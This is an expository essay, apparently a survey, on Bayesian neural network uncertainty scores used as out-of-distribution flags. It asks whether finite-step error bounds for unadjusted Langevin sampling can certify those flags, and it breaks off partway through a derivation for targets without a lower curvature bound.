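# Do Langevin Sampling Guarantees Certify the Out-of-Distribution Flags of Bayesian Neural Networks?

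## Background: flags from weight uncertainty and the argument for certifying them

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has a single fixed value for each weight. To make a prediction, a Bayesian network averages the outputs of many networks drawn from the distribution. When those outputs differ widely for an input, the training data do not determine the answer, and engineers treat the disagreement as a sign that the input may be unlike anything in the training set. A system can then withhold its prediction or pass the case to a person.

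Drawing networks from the distribution is hard. One family of methods, Langevin sampling, adds random noise to the steps of ordinary training. For distributions of a suitably simple shape, mathematicians have proved how accurate Langevin sampling is after a given number of steps. Provably accurate samples give reason to hope that the warnings computed from them are reliable too, but this depends on several assumptions about the sampler, the network and the inputs that the warnings should catch.

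### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Take a network that sorts images into classes. Write $w$ for its weights and $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability that it assigns to class $y$ when it receives image $x$. A Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, $p(w)$, which is a distribution over weights chosen before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. The training data $D$, consisting of $N$ labelled examples, enter through the likelihood: the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

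$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The result is the posterior over weights. Settings that fit the labels badly receive almost no probability, and settings that fit equally well receive probability in proportion to the prior. A modern network has millions of weights, so many settings fit. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that these settings can represent complementary solutions to the same problem. Two of them may give the same answers on every training image but different answers elsewhere.

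The network's prediction for a new input is the average over the posterior, called the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

The integral has no closed form for neural networks, so practitioners draw $M$ settings of the weights and average the outputs, as on the right. The number of draws varies widely. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a study of glaucoma images, used ten, while Raina and Schmah (2025) used 500 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*.

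### Entropy, mutual information and two example inputs

A predictive distribution near 50/50 can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when the input itself is ambiguous. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the example of a blurry photograph, which may not contain enough information to identify the object. More training data would not change that. The other cause is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data don't determine which weights are right. More data of the relevant kind would reduce it.

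Two scores are in common use, and they treat these cases differently. Both build on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution $p$ spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes have half each. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the predictive distribution, so it is computed after averaging the networks. Mutual information starts from predictive entropy and subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks. With $p_m$ for the output of the $m$-th sampled network on input $x$,

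$$I(x) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m].$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty within each network's own prediction, and the remainder comes from disagreement between networks. If all of them output the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero, even if those probabilities are close to uniform. The name comes from information theory, and the quantity equals how much one would learn about the weights from the true label of $x$. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits the use of this split in machine learning to papers by Houlsby and colleagues in 2011 and Depeweg and colleagues in 2018, among others.

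To see the difference, suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and two sampled networks. On input A, both networks give 50 percent to each class. On input B, one gives 99 percent to cat and the other 99 percent to dog.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| First network (cat / dog) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Second network (cat / dog) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
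| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the single networks | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average predictions are identical, so predictive entropy is one bit for both inputs, but their mutual information differs. On input A, every network gives both classes equal probability, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. On input B, each network is nearly certain but different networks predict different classes, so almost the whole bit is epistemic.

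Mutual information therefore looks like the better score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although experiments do not always confirm this. Raina and Schmah compared it with predictive entropy by measuring how often a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50 percent. With 5,000 handwritten digits as training data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, both scores reached about 94 percent. With 5,000 small colour photographs as training data and pictures of textures as the unfamiliar images, predictive entropy reached 97 percent and mutual information only 56 percent. Both scores remain in use, and "uncertainty score" here means either one.

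### From score to flag

Developers turn a score into a flag by choosing a threshold, and the system raises a warning for every input whose score exceeds it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag is meant to catch inputs that the distribution behind the training data would rarely or never produce, though the term has no agreed mathematical definition. Since developers can't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, they usually set the threshold using familiar inputs held back from training, for instance by accepting a warning on 5 percent of them.

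Others choose the threshold to meet a safety target. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks the organ outlines used in planning radiotherapy. The model runs 30 times on each image, each time with a random tenth of the units in its final layers switched off. This is a stand-in for sampling weights from the posterior that takes less computation. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average output. The team sorted the validation cases from least to most uncertain and set the threshold at the point where the model's detection rate for faulty outlines first fell below a required level, such as 98 percent. Any case above the threshold goes to a clinician, whether or not the model classifies the outline as faulty.

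Handing a case to a person, often called deferral, is one of several responses to a flag. The simplest is abstention, in which the system gives no answer. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the aim as a model that signals "I don't know". Abstaining may not help a machine that has to keep acting. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, consider robots that hand over a task or request new demonstrations when their training data support a situation poorly. *Assured autonomy* (2025) sets out a graded fallback in which a breach of a hard threshold narrows the system's available actions, repeated breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires human authorization.

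*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a Dutch breast cancer screening study in which a model estimated the probability of cancer for each mammogram and its uncertainty about that estimate. Uncertain exams went to two radiologists, the usual number in the Netherlands, and the model decided the rest alone. The researchers tried the scheme on 41,469 past exams, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test the result. The model decided 38 percent of exams, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam. The uncertainty score was the entropy of an averaged output. In earlier work on the same problem, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) ran the network repeatedly while randomly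 varying its depth and averaged the outputs.

Two patients from the study show why the choice of uncertainty threshold matters. Under the model alone, a 67-year-old woman with an invasive tumour would have been sent home. Her exam had an uncertainty score of 0.86, so under the hybrid scheme radiologists would have seen it. A 52-year-old woman also had cancer, and the model's probability was again too low. Her score of 0.57 counted as certain, so no radiologist would have seen her exam. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid scheme would have missed because a wrong prediction counted as certain.

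The mammogram flag marks predictions that may be wrong, whether or not the image is unusual. An OOD flag is meant to mark only unfamiliar inputs, so a false alarm is a flag on a familiar input, and a miss is an OOD input that gets no flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Assured autonomy* adds that the threshold must also balance detection delay and the reviewers' workload, since every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

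Lowering the threshold to catch more unfamiliar inputs can also flag many familiar ones. When Raina and Schmah set it low enough to catch 95 percent of the clothing pictures, mutual information also flagged 21 percent of ordinary digits. For the colour photographs, catching 95 percent of images from a closely related collection meant flagging 54 percent of the familiar ones. In a similar comparison of digits and clothing, Valdenegro-Toro found familiar images with high entropy and unfamiliar ones with low entropy. The unfamiliar images with low entropy are more troublesome because they are hard to catch without flagging many familiar ones. If every sampled network gives 99 percent to the same class, predictive entropy is 0.08 bits and mutual information is zero, and a threshold low enough to catch that input would also flag most of the familiar inputs on which the network performs best.

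### Langevin sampling

Everything so far has taken for granted a supply of weights drawn from the posterior. Langevin sampling produces them with a small change to the way networks normally train. Define the potential $V(w)$ as the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant:

$$V(w) = -\log p(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

$V$ is the usual training loss summed over the data, plus a penalty from the prior. In the landscape defined by $V$, low ground corresponds to probable weights. Ordinary training moves downhill until it settles at the bottom of a valley, which gives one setting of the weights. Langevin sampling also moves downhill but adds a random kick at every step, so the weights keep moving, mostly over low ground and sometimes up the slopes. The weights recorded along the way are a sample of many plausible networks.

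If the random kicks are the right size relative to the slope and the steps are infinitely small, the share of time that the weights spend in any region approaches the posterior probability of that region. Computers have to take finite steps, which introduces an error. For a one-dimensional bell curve with variance 1, a step size of 0.1 yields samples with a variance of about 1.05, however long the process runs. Some samplers remove this error with an accept-or-reject test after each step. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) omits the test and uses small steps to limit the error. Durmus and Moulines (2015) analyse ULA in *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*.

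Each ULA step needs the gradient of $V$, and computing it means going through the entire training set. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient with an estimate from a small random batch of examples. The two algorithms, ULA and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), differ only in that term:

| | Update rule | Examples read per step |
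|---|---|---|
| ULA | $w_{k+1} = w_k - \gamma\,\nabla V(w_k) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,Z_{k+1}$ | all $N$ |
| SGLD | $w_{k+1} = w_k - \gamma\,\widehat{\nabla V}(w_k) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,Z_{k+1}$ | a minibatch of $n$ |

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $Z_{k+1}$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each weight. (Welling and Teh write the step size as $\epsilon$, which equals $2\gamma$.) For a minibatch $B$ of $n$ examples, the estimated gradient is

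$$\widehat{\nabla V}(w) = -\nabla\log p(w) - \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The factor $N/n$ scales the minibatch up to the size of the full data set, so that the estimate is right on average. Using minibatches can greatly reduce the computation per step. When Welling and Teh trained a classifier on census records, they used ten of about 26,000 training examples at each step. They also shrank the step size towards zero during the run, so that the added Gaussian noise would eventually be much larger than the noise from the choice of minibatch.

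Researchers already compute the scores defined above from samples of this kind. For example, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) draws weights with a stochastic-gradient sampler and splits the entropy of each prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part (the mutual information).

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a developer samples a network's weights with a Langevin algorithm, computes an uncertainty score for each input, and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. The developer wants a mathematical guarantee that this procedure will flag unfamiliar inputs. Deriving that guarantee from the Langevin theorems requires five premises.

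1. A theorem bounds the sampler's error. After a stated number of steps, the distribution of the sampled weights lies within a stated distance of the target distribution. Durmus and Moulines give bounds of this sort in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event.

2. The sampler that the developer runs is the one in the theorem. The gradient, the step size and the number of steps all have to match, so a bound for ULA with full gradients applies to a run of ULA with full gradients.

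3. The network's posterior meets the theorem's conditions. These concern the shape of the potential. A typical theorem requires $V$ to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and the classic results also require $V$ to be convex, like a single bowl. A distribution with a convex potential is called log-concave.

4. A small error in the weight distribution means a small error in the score. The theorem is about weights, whereas the flag depends on the outputs that those weights produce for one particular input.

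5. The exact posterior's score is high on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning spell out the underlying assumption: networks drawn from the posterior must agree on familiar inputs and disagree on OOD ones.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the distribution of the sampled weights is close to the true posterior. Premise 4 then ensures that the computed score for any input differs from the exact posterior's score by at most some small amount $\eta$. This ignores the random error of averaging over finitely many networks, which shrinks as the number of networks grows. If premise 5 holds strongly enough that the exact score of every OOD input exceeds the threshold $t$ by more than $\eta$, every computed OOD score is above $t$ and there are no misses. If the exact score of every familiar input is also below $t - \eta$, there are no false alarms either. With a threshold of 0.5 bits and $\eta = 0.05$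 bits, the guarantee would cover OOD inputs with exact scores above 0.55 and familiar inputs with exact scores below 0.45.

A longer run with smaller steps can reduce $\eta$ when the first four premises hold. It does not affect premise 5, which the argument would need even with a perfect sampler.

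## What the finite-step bounds for log-concave targets prove

The first premise, a theorem that bounds the sampler's error, holds for ULA when the curvature of the potential $V$ stays between two positive numbers. Under this assumption, *Theoretical guarantees for approximate sampling from smooth and log-concave densities* (Dalalyan, 2014) gave the first bound for this algorithm in which the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the number of weights, $d$. *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* (Pedrotti and Whalley, August 2026) reduced this growth to $\sqrt{d}$ under the same assumption.

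### Curvature bounds on the potential

With a single weight, the curvature of $V$ is its second derivative. With $d$ weights the curvature depends on the direction, and the matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 V(w)$, holds the curvature in every direction at the point $w$. The standard assumption is that two numbers $0 < \alpha \le \beta$ exist such that

$$\alpha I \;\preceq\; \nabla^2 V(w) \;\preceq\; \beta I \qquad \text{for every } w.$$

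This means that the curvature is between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every point and in every direction. The lower bound makes the target strongly log-concave, and the upper bound makes it smooth. A Gaussian with variance $1/A$, where $A$ is called the precision, satisfies both. Its potential is the parabola $\tfrac{A}{2}w^2$, whose curvature is $A$ everywhere, so $\alpha = \beta = A$.

The lower bound can fail in two ways. The potential $\sqrt{1+w^2}$ has positive curvature everywhere, but the curvature falls from 1 at $w = 0$ to about 0.001 at $w = 10$ and eventually drops below any positive $\alpha$. The density is therefore log-concave but not strongly log-concave. A density with two well-separated peaks fails the bound more seriously, because its potential has negative curvature on the ridge between its two valleys.

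Smoothness fails for the potential $w^4$ because its curvature, $12w^2$, grows without limit. Its sides become so steep that a fixed step size overshoots. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient step from $w = 3$ lands at $-7.8$, and the next one lands at 182. According to Dalalyan, Roberts and Tweedie warned in 1996 that a poorly chosen step size can make ULA's iterates diverge to infinity, and later research concentrated on versions with an accept-or-reject test. Under the two curvature bounds, a step size of at most $1/\beta$ prevents this overshooting.

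The ratio $\kappa = \beta/\alpha$ is the condition number. Consider a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 10 in the other. Its potential is a long, narrow valley with curvatures 1 and 0.01, so $\kappa = 100$. The steep walls limit the step size to about 1, and at that size each step covers only 1 percent of the remaining distance along the valley floor. A sampler that starts far along the valley therefore needs about 460 steps to reduce its distance from the centre to a hundredth of the starting value. Measuring the second coordinate in units of ten would make the valley round and reduce $\kappa$ to 1. This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, helps whenever the developer knows roughly which directions are steep and which are shallow.

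### Three ways to measure the error

The theorems compare the distribution $\mu$ of the sampled weights with the target $\pi$, and they do so with three different measures. The Wasserstein-2 distance ($W_2$) pairs draws from the two distributions as closely as possible and takes the root-mean-square gap:

$$W_2(\mu,\pi) = \Big(\inf\; \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of drawing $X$ from $\mu$ and $Y$ from $\pi$ jointly. It has the same units as the weights. The total variation distance from the first premise lies between 0 and 1. With $E$ ranging over all events, it is

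$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi) = \sup_E |\mu(E) - \pi(E)|.$$

The third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \int \mu(w)\,\log\frac{\mu(w)}{\pi(w)}\,dw.$$

KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping $\mu$ and $\pi$ changes its value. It is often the easiest of the three to bound, however, and Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on it into one on total variation:

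$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart have a $W_2$ distance of 0.1 and a KL divergence of 0.005. Pinsker's inequality then implies that their total variation distance is at most 0.05, and the true value is about 0.04.

Two distributions can be close in $W_2$ but far apart in total variation, or the reverse. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single point, and the two points are 0.001 apart, $W_2$ is 0.001 but the total variation distance is 1. Moving 1 percent of a distribution's probability a distance of 1,000 produces a total variation distance of only 0.01 but a $W_2$ of 100. A small $W_2$ guarantees accurate averages for quantities that change at a bounded rate as the weights change, while a small total variation distance guarantees them for quantities that stay within fixed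 limits, however abruptly they change.

### Not yet converged, and converged to the wrong place

Write $h$ for the step size (the $\gamma$ of the update rule above) and $\mu_k$ for the distribution of the weights after $k$ steps. With $h$ fixed, $\mu_k$ approaches a limit $\hat\pi$ that generally differs from $\pi$. The triangle inequality splits the error accordingly:

$$W_2(\mu_k,\pi) \;\le\; W_2(\mu_k,\hat\pi) + W_2(\hat\pi,\pi).$$

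More steps reduce the first term. The second, the bias, depends on the step size alone.

A one-dimensional bell curve with precision $A$ shows both terms exactly. The gradient of $V$ is $Aw$, so ULA becomes

$$w_{k+1} = (1-hA)\,w_k + \sqrt{2h}\,Z_{k+1}.$$

If the variance has settled at some value $s^2$, one more step must leave it unchanged, which means $s^2 = (1-hA)^2 s^2 + 2h$. Solving for $s^2$ gives

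$$s^2 = \frac{2}{A(2-hA)}.$$

The correct variance is $1/A$. With $hA = 0.1$ the variance is $1.053/A$, about 5 percent too large, as mentioned earlier, and the standard deviation is 2.6 percent too large. The table shows a run with this step size that starts ten standard deviations from the centre, with lengths in units of the target's standard deviation.

| Steps | Mean | Variance | $W_2$ to target |
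|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.92 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 1.05 | 0.026 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After 100 steps the starting point no longer matters, and the remaining error of 0.026 is all bias. Halving the step size would roughly halve the bias, to 0.013, but the run would need about twice as many steps because the mean would shrink by 5 percent per step instead of 10.

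ULA is biased because it alternates a gradient step, which concentrates the distribution, with added noise, which spreads it out, and at a finite step size these two moves do not balance at $\pi$. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (Wibisono, 2018) argues that using finite steps does not by itself explain the bias, since gradient descent also replaces a continuous process with finite steps and still converges to the exact minimum. The paper also describes a symmetrised version of ULA that removes the bias for Gaussian targets, but each step requires solving an equation that involves the gradient at the new, still unknown position.

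### The bound of August 2026

For potentials other than parabolas the bias has no such formula, and a theorem has to bound it. Pedrotti and Whalley assume the two curvature bounds and a step size $h \le 1/\beta$, and prove that

$$W_2(\hat\pi,\pi) \;\le\; 6h\sqrt{\kappa\beta d}.$$

The distance to $\hat\pi$ shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\alpha h$ per step, so the total error after $k$ steps satisfies

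$$W_2(\mu_k,\pi) \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)^k\, W_2(\mu_0,\hat\pi) + 6h\sqrt{\kappa\beta d}.$$

To turn this into a step count, one needs a target accuracy that does not depend on the units of the weights. A density with strong log-concavity constant $\alpha$ has a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ in any direction, so $\sqrt{\alpha}\,W_2$ expresses the error as a multiple of that length. To bring $\sqrt{\alpha}\,W_2$ down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

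$$h = \frac1\beta \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{12\sqrt d}\Big), \qquad k \;\ge\; \kappa\,\max\!\Big(1,\frac{12\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\Big)\log\!\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt\alpha\,W_2(\mu_0,\hat\pi)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

This choice of $h$ makes the bias at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the run then has to be long enough for the other term to fall below $\varepsilon/2$. Apart from the logarithm, the step count is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$. It doubles if the number of weights quadruples, the allowed error halves, or the condition number doubles. The starting point has little influence. *High-dimensional Bayesian inference via the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Durmus and Moulines, 2016) shows that a run that begins at the minimum of $V$ starts within $\sqrt{d/\alpha}$ of the target. The logarithm is then only about 10, even with a million weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

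### Why the local errors partly cancel

The proof compares two processes that start from the same point, drawn from $\pi$, and receive the same random noise, a construction called synchronous coupling. The first is the continuous-time Langevin process $X_t$, which has distribution $\pi$ at all times because it starts from $\pi$. The second is ULA, with iterates $\hat X_k$. Since $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square gap over all possible couplings, the gap under this coupling is an upper bound on it.

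The kicks are the same, so they drop out of the difference $Z_k = X_{kh} - \hat X_k$. What remains is

$$Z_{k+1} = (I - hH_k)\,Z_k + D_k.$$

Here $H_k$ is the average of $\nabla^2 V$ along the line between the two positions, so its eigenvalues also lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $h \le 1/\beta$, multiplying a gap by $I - hH_k$ reduces its length to at most $1-\alpha h$ times what it was. This contraction, which appears in the bound above, comes directly from strong log-concavity.

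The term $D_k$ is the new error made in step $k$. ULA uses the gradient from the start of the step for the whole step, while the ideal process follows the gradient as it changes. During a step, noise moves the ideal process by about $\sqrt{2hd}$, which can change the gradient by up to $\beta\sqrt{2hd}$. Over a time $h$, this change produces an error of order $h^{3/2}\beta\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose that all these errors pointed the same way. Contraction wears off old errors at a rate of $\alpha h$ per step, so the accumulated gap would be about the error of one step divided by $\alpha h$:

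$$\frac{h^{3/2}\beta\sqrt d}{\alpha h} = \kappa\sqrt{hd}.$$

Early $W_2$ bounds had exactly this form. It makes accuracy expensive, since halving the bias requires a quarter of the step size.

The errors do not all point the same way, however, because random noise causes most of the change in the gradient. Pedrotti and Whalley split each one into two parts:

$$D_k = \big[g(X_{kh}) - g(X_{(k+1)h})\big] + M_{k+1}.$$

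The function $g$ solves an equation chosen to make the split work. In the bracket, the amount subtracted at one step returns with the opposite sign at the next, so most of it cancels along the run. The remainder $M_{k+1}$ has mean zero given everything that happened before. Errors of that kind add up like the steps of a random walk: a hundred of size 1 typically sum to about 10, and not to 100. Their squares add, so the mean-square gap is at most about

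$$\frac{18\,h^3\beta^2 d}{\alpha h} = 18\,h^2\kappa\beta d.$$

The remainder after the cancellation raises the 18 to 19. The square root of 19 is about 4.4, the function $g$ adds at most 1, and rounding up gives the constant 6. The bias is now proportional to $h$ instead of $\sqrt h$.

Wibisono asked in 2018 whether the two curvature bounds alone are enough to prove a bias proportional to $h$. Earlier proofs also needed bounds on the third derivatives of $V$.

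### From $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$

Dalalyan began by comparing sampling with optimisation. Under the same curvature bounds, gradient descent finds the minimum of $V$ to within $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and, for a given starting height above the minimum, does not depend on $d$. No comparable guarantee existed for sampling. The 2014 theorem bounds the total variation distance by comparing whole trajectories of ULA and the ideal process in KL divergence and then applying Pinsker's inequality. It requires on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Most of the growth with $d$ comes from the starting distribution, whose chi-squared divergence from the target (another measure of mismatch used in the proof) can be exponentially large in $d$, so the running time $kh$ must grow in proportion to $d$. From a "warm start", a distribution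 already fairly close to the target, the count falls to $d/\varepsilon^2$. Dalalyan also points out that, at a fixed step size, the bound gets worse as the run gets longer, because differences between whole trajectories keep accumulating even after the distribution of final positions has settled.

Durmus and Moulines (2015) proved a bound of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ in total variation without a warm start. In 2016 they gave explicit bounds in $W_2$, also of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, which improve to order $d/\varepsilon$ if the curvature changes at a bounded rate. Bonis (2016) obtained order $d/\varepsilon$ under a similar condition in *Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance for the Langevin Monte Carlo algorithm*.

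Durmus, Majewski and Miasojedow (2018), in *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo via convex optimization*, found a much shorter argument. They treat ULA as a descent method whose "position" is a whole distribution, and prove that a single step from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ satisfies

$$2h\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu'\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)\,W_2^2(\mu,\pi) - W_2^2(\mu',\pi) + 2h^2\beta d.$$

A step leaves the limit $\hat\pi$ unchanged, so $\mu = \mu' = \hat\pi$. Rearranging gives $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi) \le \beta d h$ and $W_2^2(\hat\pi,\pi) \le 2\kappa d h$. The $W_2$ bias is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa h d}$, which improves on $\kappa\sqrt{hd}$ when $\kappa$ is large.

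| Result | Distance | Order of the step count | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalalyan, 2014 | TV | $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Dalalyan, 2014 | TV | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | warm start |
| Durmus and Moulines, 2015 | TV | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Durmus and Moulines, 2016 | $W_2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Durmus and Moulines, 2016 | $W_2$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | curvature changes at a bounded rate |
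| Durmus and colleagues, 2018 | $W_2$ | $\kappa d/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Durmus and colleagues, 2018 | KL | $d/\varepsilon$ | none |
| Pedrotti and Whalley, 2026 | $W_2$ | $\kappa\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ | none |

The table leaves out logarithms, and it shows $\kappa$ only in the two rows where the comparison turns on it.

A better rate does not mean a smaller number at every step size. For the one-dimensional bell curve, the exact bias and the two most recent $W_2$ bounds, in units of the standard deviation, are:

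| $hA$ | Exact bias | 2018 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.045 | 0.006 |

The 2026 bound is the smaller of the two only when $h\beta$ is below $1/18$. In that range it shrinks at the same rate as the true bias but stays more than twenty times larger. A developer who follows the theorem will therefore run the sampler longer than a target like this requires, as is usual with a guarantee that covers every potential between the two curvature bounds.

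### Which rates are the best possible

Gaussian targets also limit how far these bounds can be improved. In $d$ dimensions, with the same precision $A$ in each, every coordinate has the same small error. Squared errors add across coordinates in $W_2$, so the bias is $\sqrt d$ times the one-dimensional value. With a million weights and $hA = 0.1$, the bias is about 26 standard deviations, although each weight is off by only 0.026. No $W_2$ bound that covers these targets can therefore remove the factor $\sqrt d$ or make the bias shrink faster than $h$. The linear dependence on $\kappa$ is also unavoidable, because when the target is much wider in one direction than another, the sampler needs about $\kappa$ steps to cross the wide direction.

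These examples test each factor separately. For Gaussian targets with unequal precisions, Wibisono's bias formula gives a step count of order $\max\{\kappa, \sqrt{\kappa d}/\varepsilon\}$. This is smaller than $\kappa\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ when $\kappa$ is large, so Gaussian targets alone do not show that the product of the three factors is the best possible.

The factor $\sqrt d$ matters less if only a few combinations of the weights are of interest. Chen, Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models*, replace $W_2$ with a distance that measures the gap in the worst single direction. For Gaussian targets, the bias in this distance is at most of order $h\sqrt\beta$, whatever the dimension. They also study posteriors with a Gaussian prior and one smooth, strongly convex loss per training example, where each loss depends on a single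 linear combination of the weights. With randomly drawn data, the step count is of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon$ when the number of examples $N$ is at most of order $d$, and of order $1/\varepsilon$ when $N$ is at least of order $d^2$. When $N$ is close to $d$, the step count can still be as high as $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$. In simulations of logistic regression with 20 weights, the error in the posterior mean followed the same pattern and peaked when $N$ was close to $d$.

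### What a run has to satisfy

If a run meets every condition of the theorem, a developer can calculate its length in advance, without inspecting the samples for signs of convergence.

These bounds require each step to use the full gradient, computed from all $N$ training examples. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) restates the ULA bound as $\sqrt\alpha\,W_2(\hat\pi,\pi) \le 6h\beta\sqrt d$, which needs further terms when the gradient is only an estimate.

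The developer must also know $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or at least a lower bound on $\alpha$ and an upper bound on $\beta$. If the true $\beta$ is four times the assumed value, a step size of one over the assumed value multiplies the displacement from the centre by $-3$ at each step along the steepest direction of a bell curve, and the run visibly diverges. If the true $\alpha$ is a tenth of the assumed value, the run stops after a tenth of the steps it needs, with no visible sign of failure. The weights may look settled in the steep directions when they have barely moved along the shallow ones.

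The theorem uses a constant step size. Durmus and Moulines also show that if the steps shrink in proportion to $1/k$ and the first step is large enough, the squared $W_2$ error falls in proportion to $1/k$, so no bias remains in the limit.

Finally, $\mu_k$ is the distribution of one set of weights at the end of one run. To obtain $M$ independent networks with this guarantee, the developer has to start $M$ independent runs and keep the last iterate of each. Recording many iterates from a single run is more convenient, but successive iterates resemble each other, and the bound on $\mu_k$ does not cover their average. Durmus and Moulines give separate bounds for such averages, under which a single run needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^4$ steps to bring the typical error down to $\varepsilon$, or $d/\varepsilon^3$ if the curvature changes at a bounded rate. Restarting also takes on the order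 of $d/\varepsilon^4$ steps, since it requires $1/\varepsilon^2$ independent runs of $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps each.

### The cost of having no lower curvature bound

When the target is log-concave but $\alpha = 0$, the contraction factor $1-\alpha h$ equals 1 and $\kappa$ is infinite, so the 2026 bound gives no information. Two copies of ULA with the same kicks still do not move apart, but the assumptions guarantee no rate at which they come together. On a flat valley floor of width $R$, for example, the sampler is a random walk with kicks of size $\sqrt{2h}$, and crossing the floor takes on the order of $R^2/h$ steps.

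Guarantees exist for this case, but they require many more steps. Dalalyan adds a weak quadratic penalty to $V$, which makes the target strongly log-concave, and samples from the altered target. A weaker penalty distorts the target less but leaves a larger condition number, and the best compromise takes on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^4$ steps to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Durmus and Moulines work with the original target and reduce the number of steps to the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$.

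The one-step inequality of Durmus and colleagues remains valid at $\alpha = 0$. Adding it up over a run of $n$ steps makes the $W_2$ terms cancel in pairs and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\mu_n\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \frac{W_2^2(\mu_0,\pi)}{2hn} + \beta d h,$$

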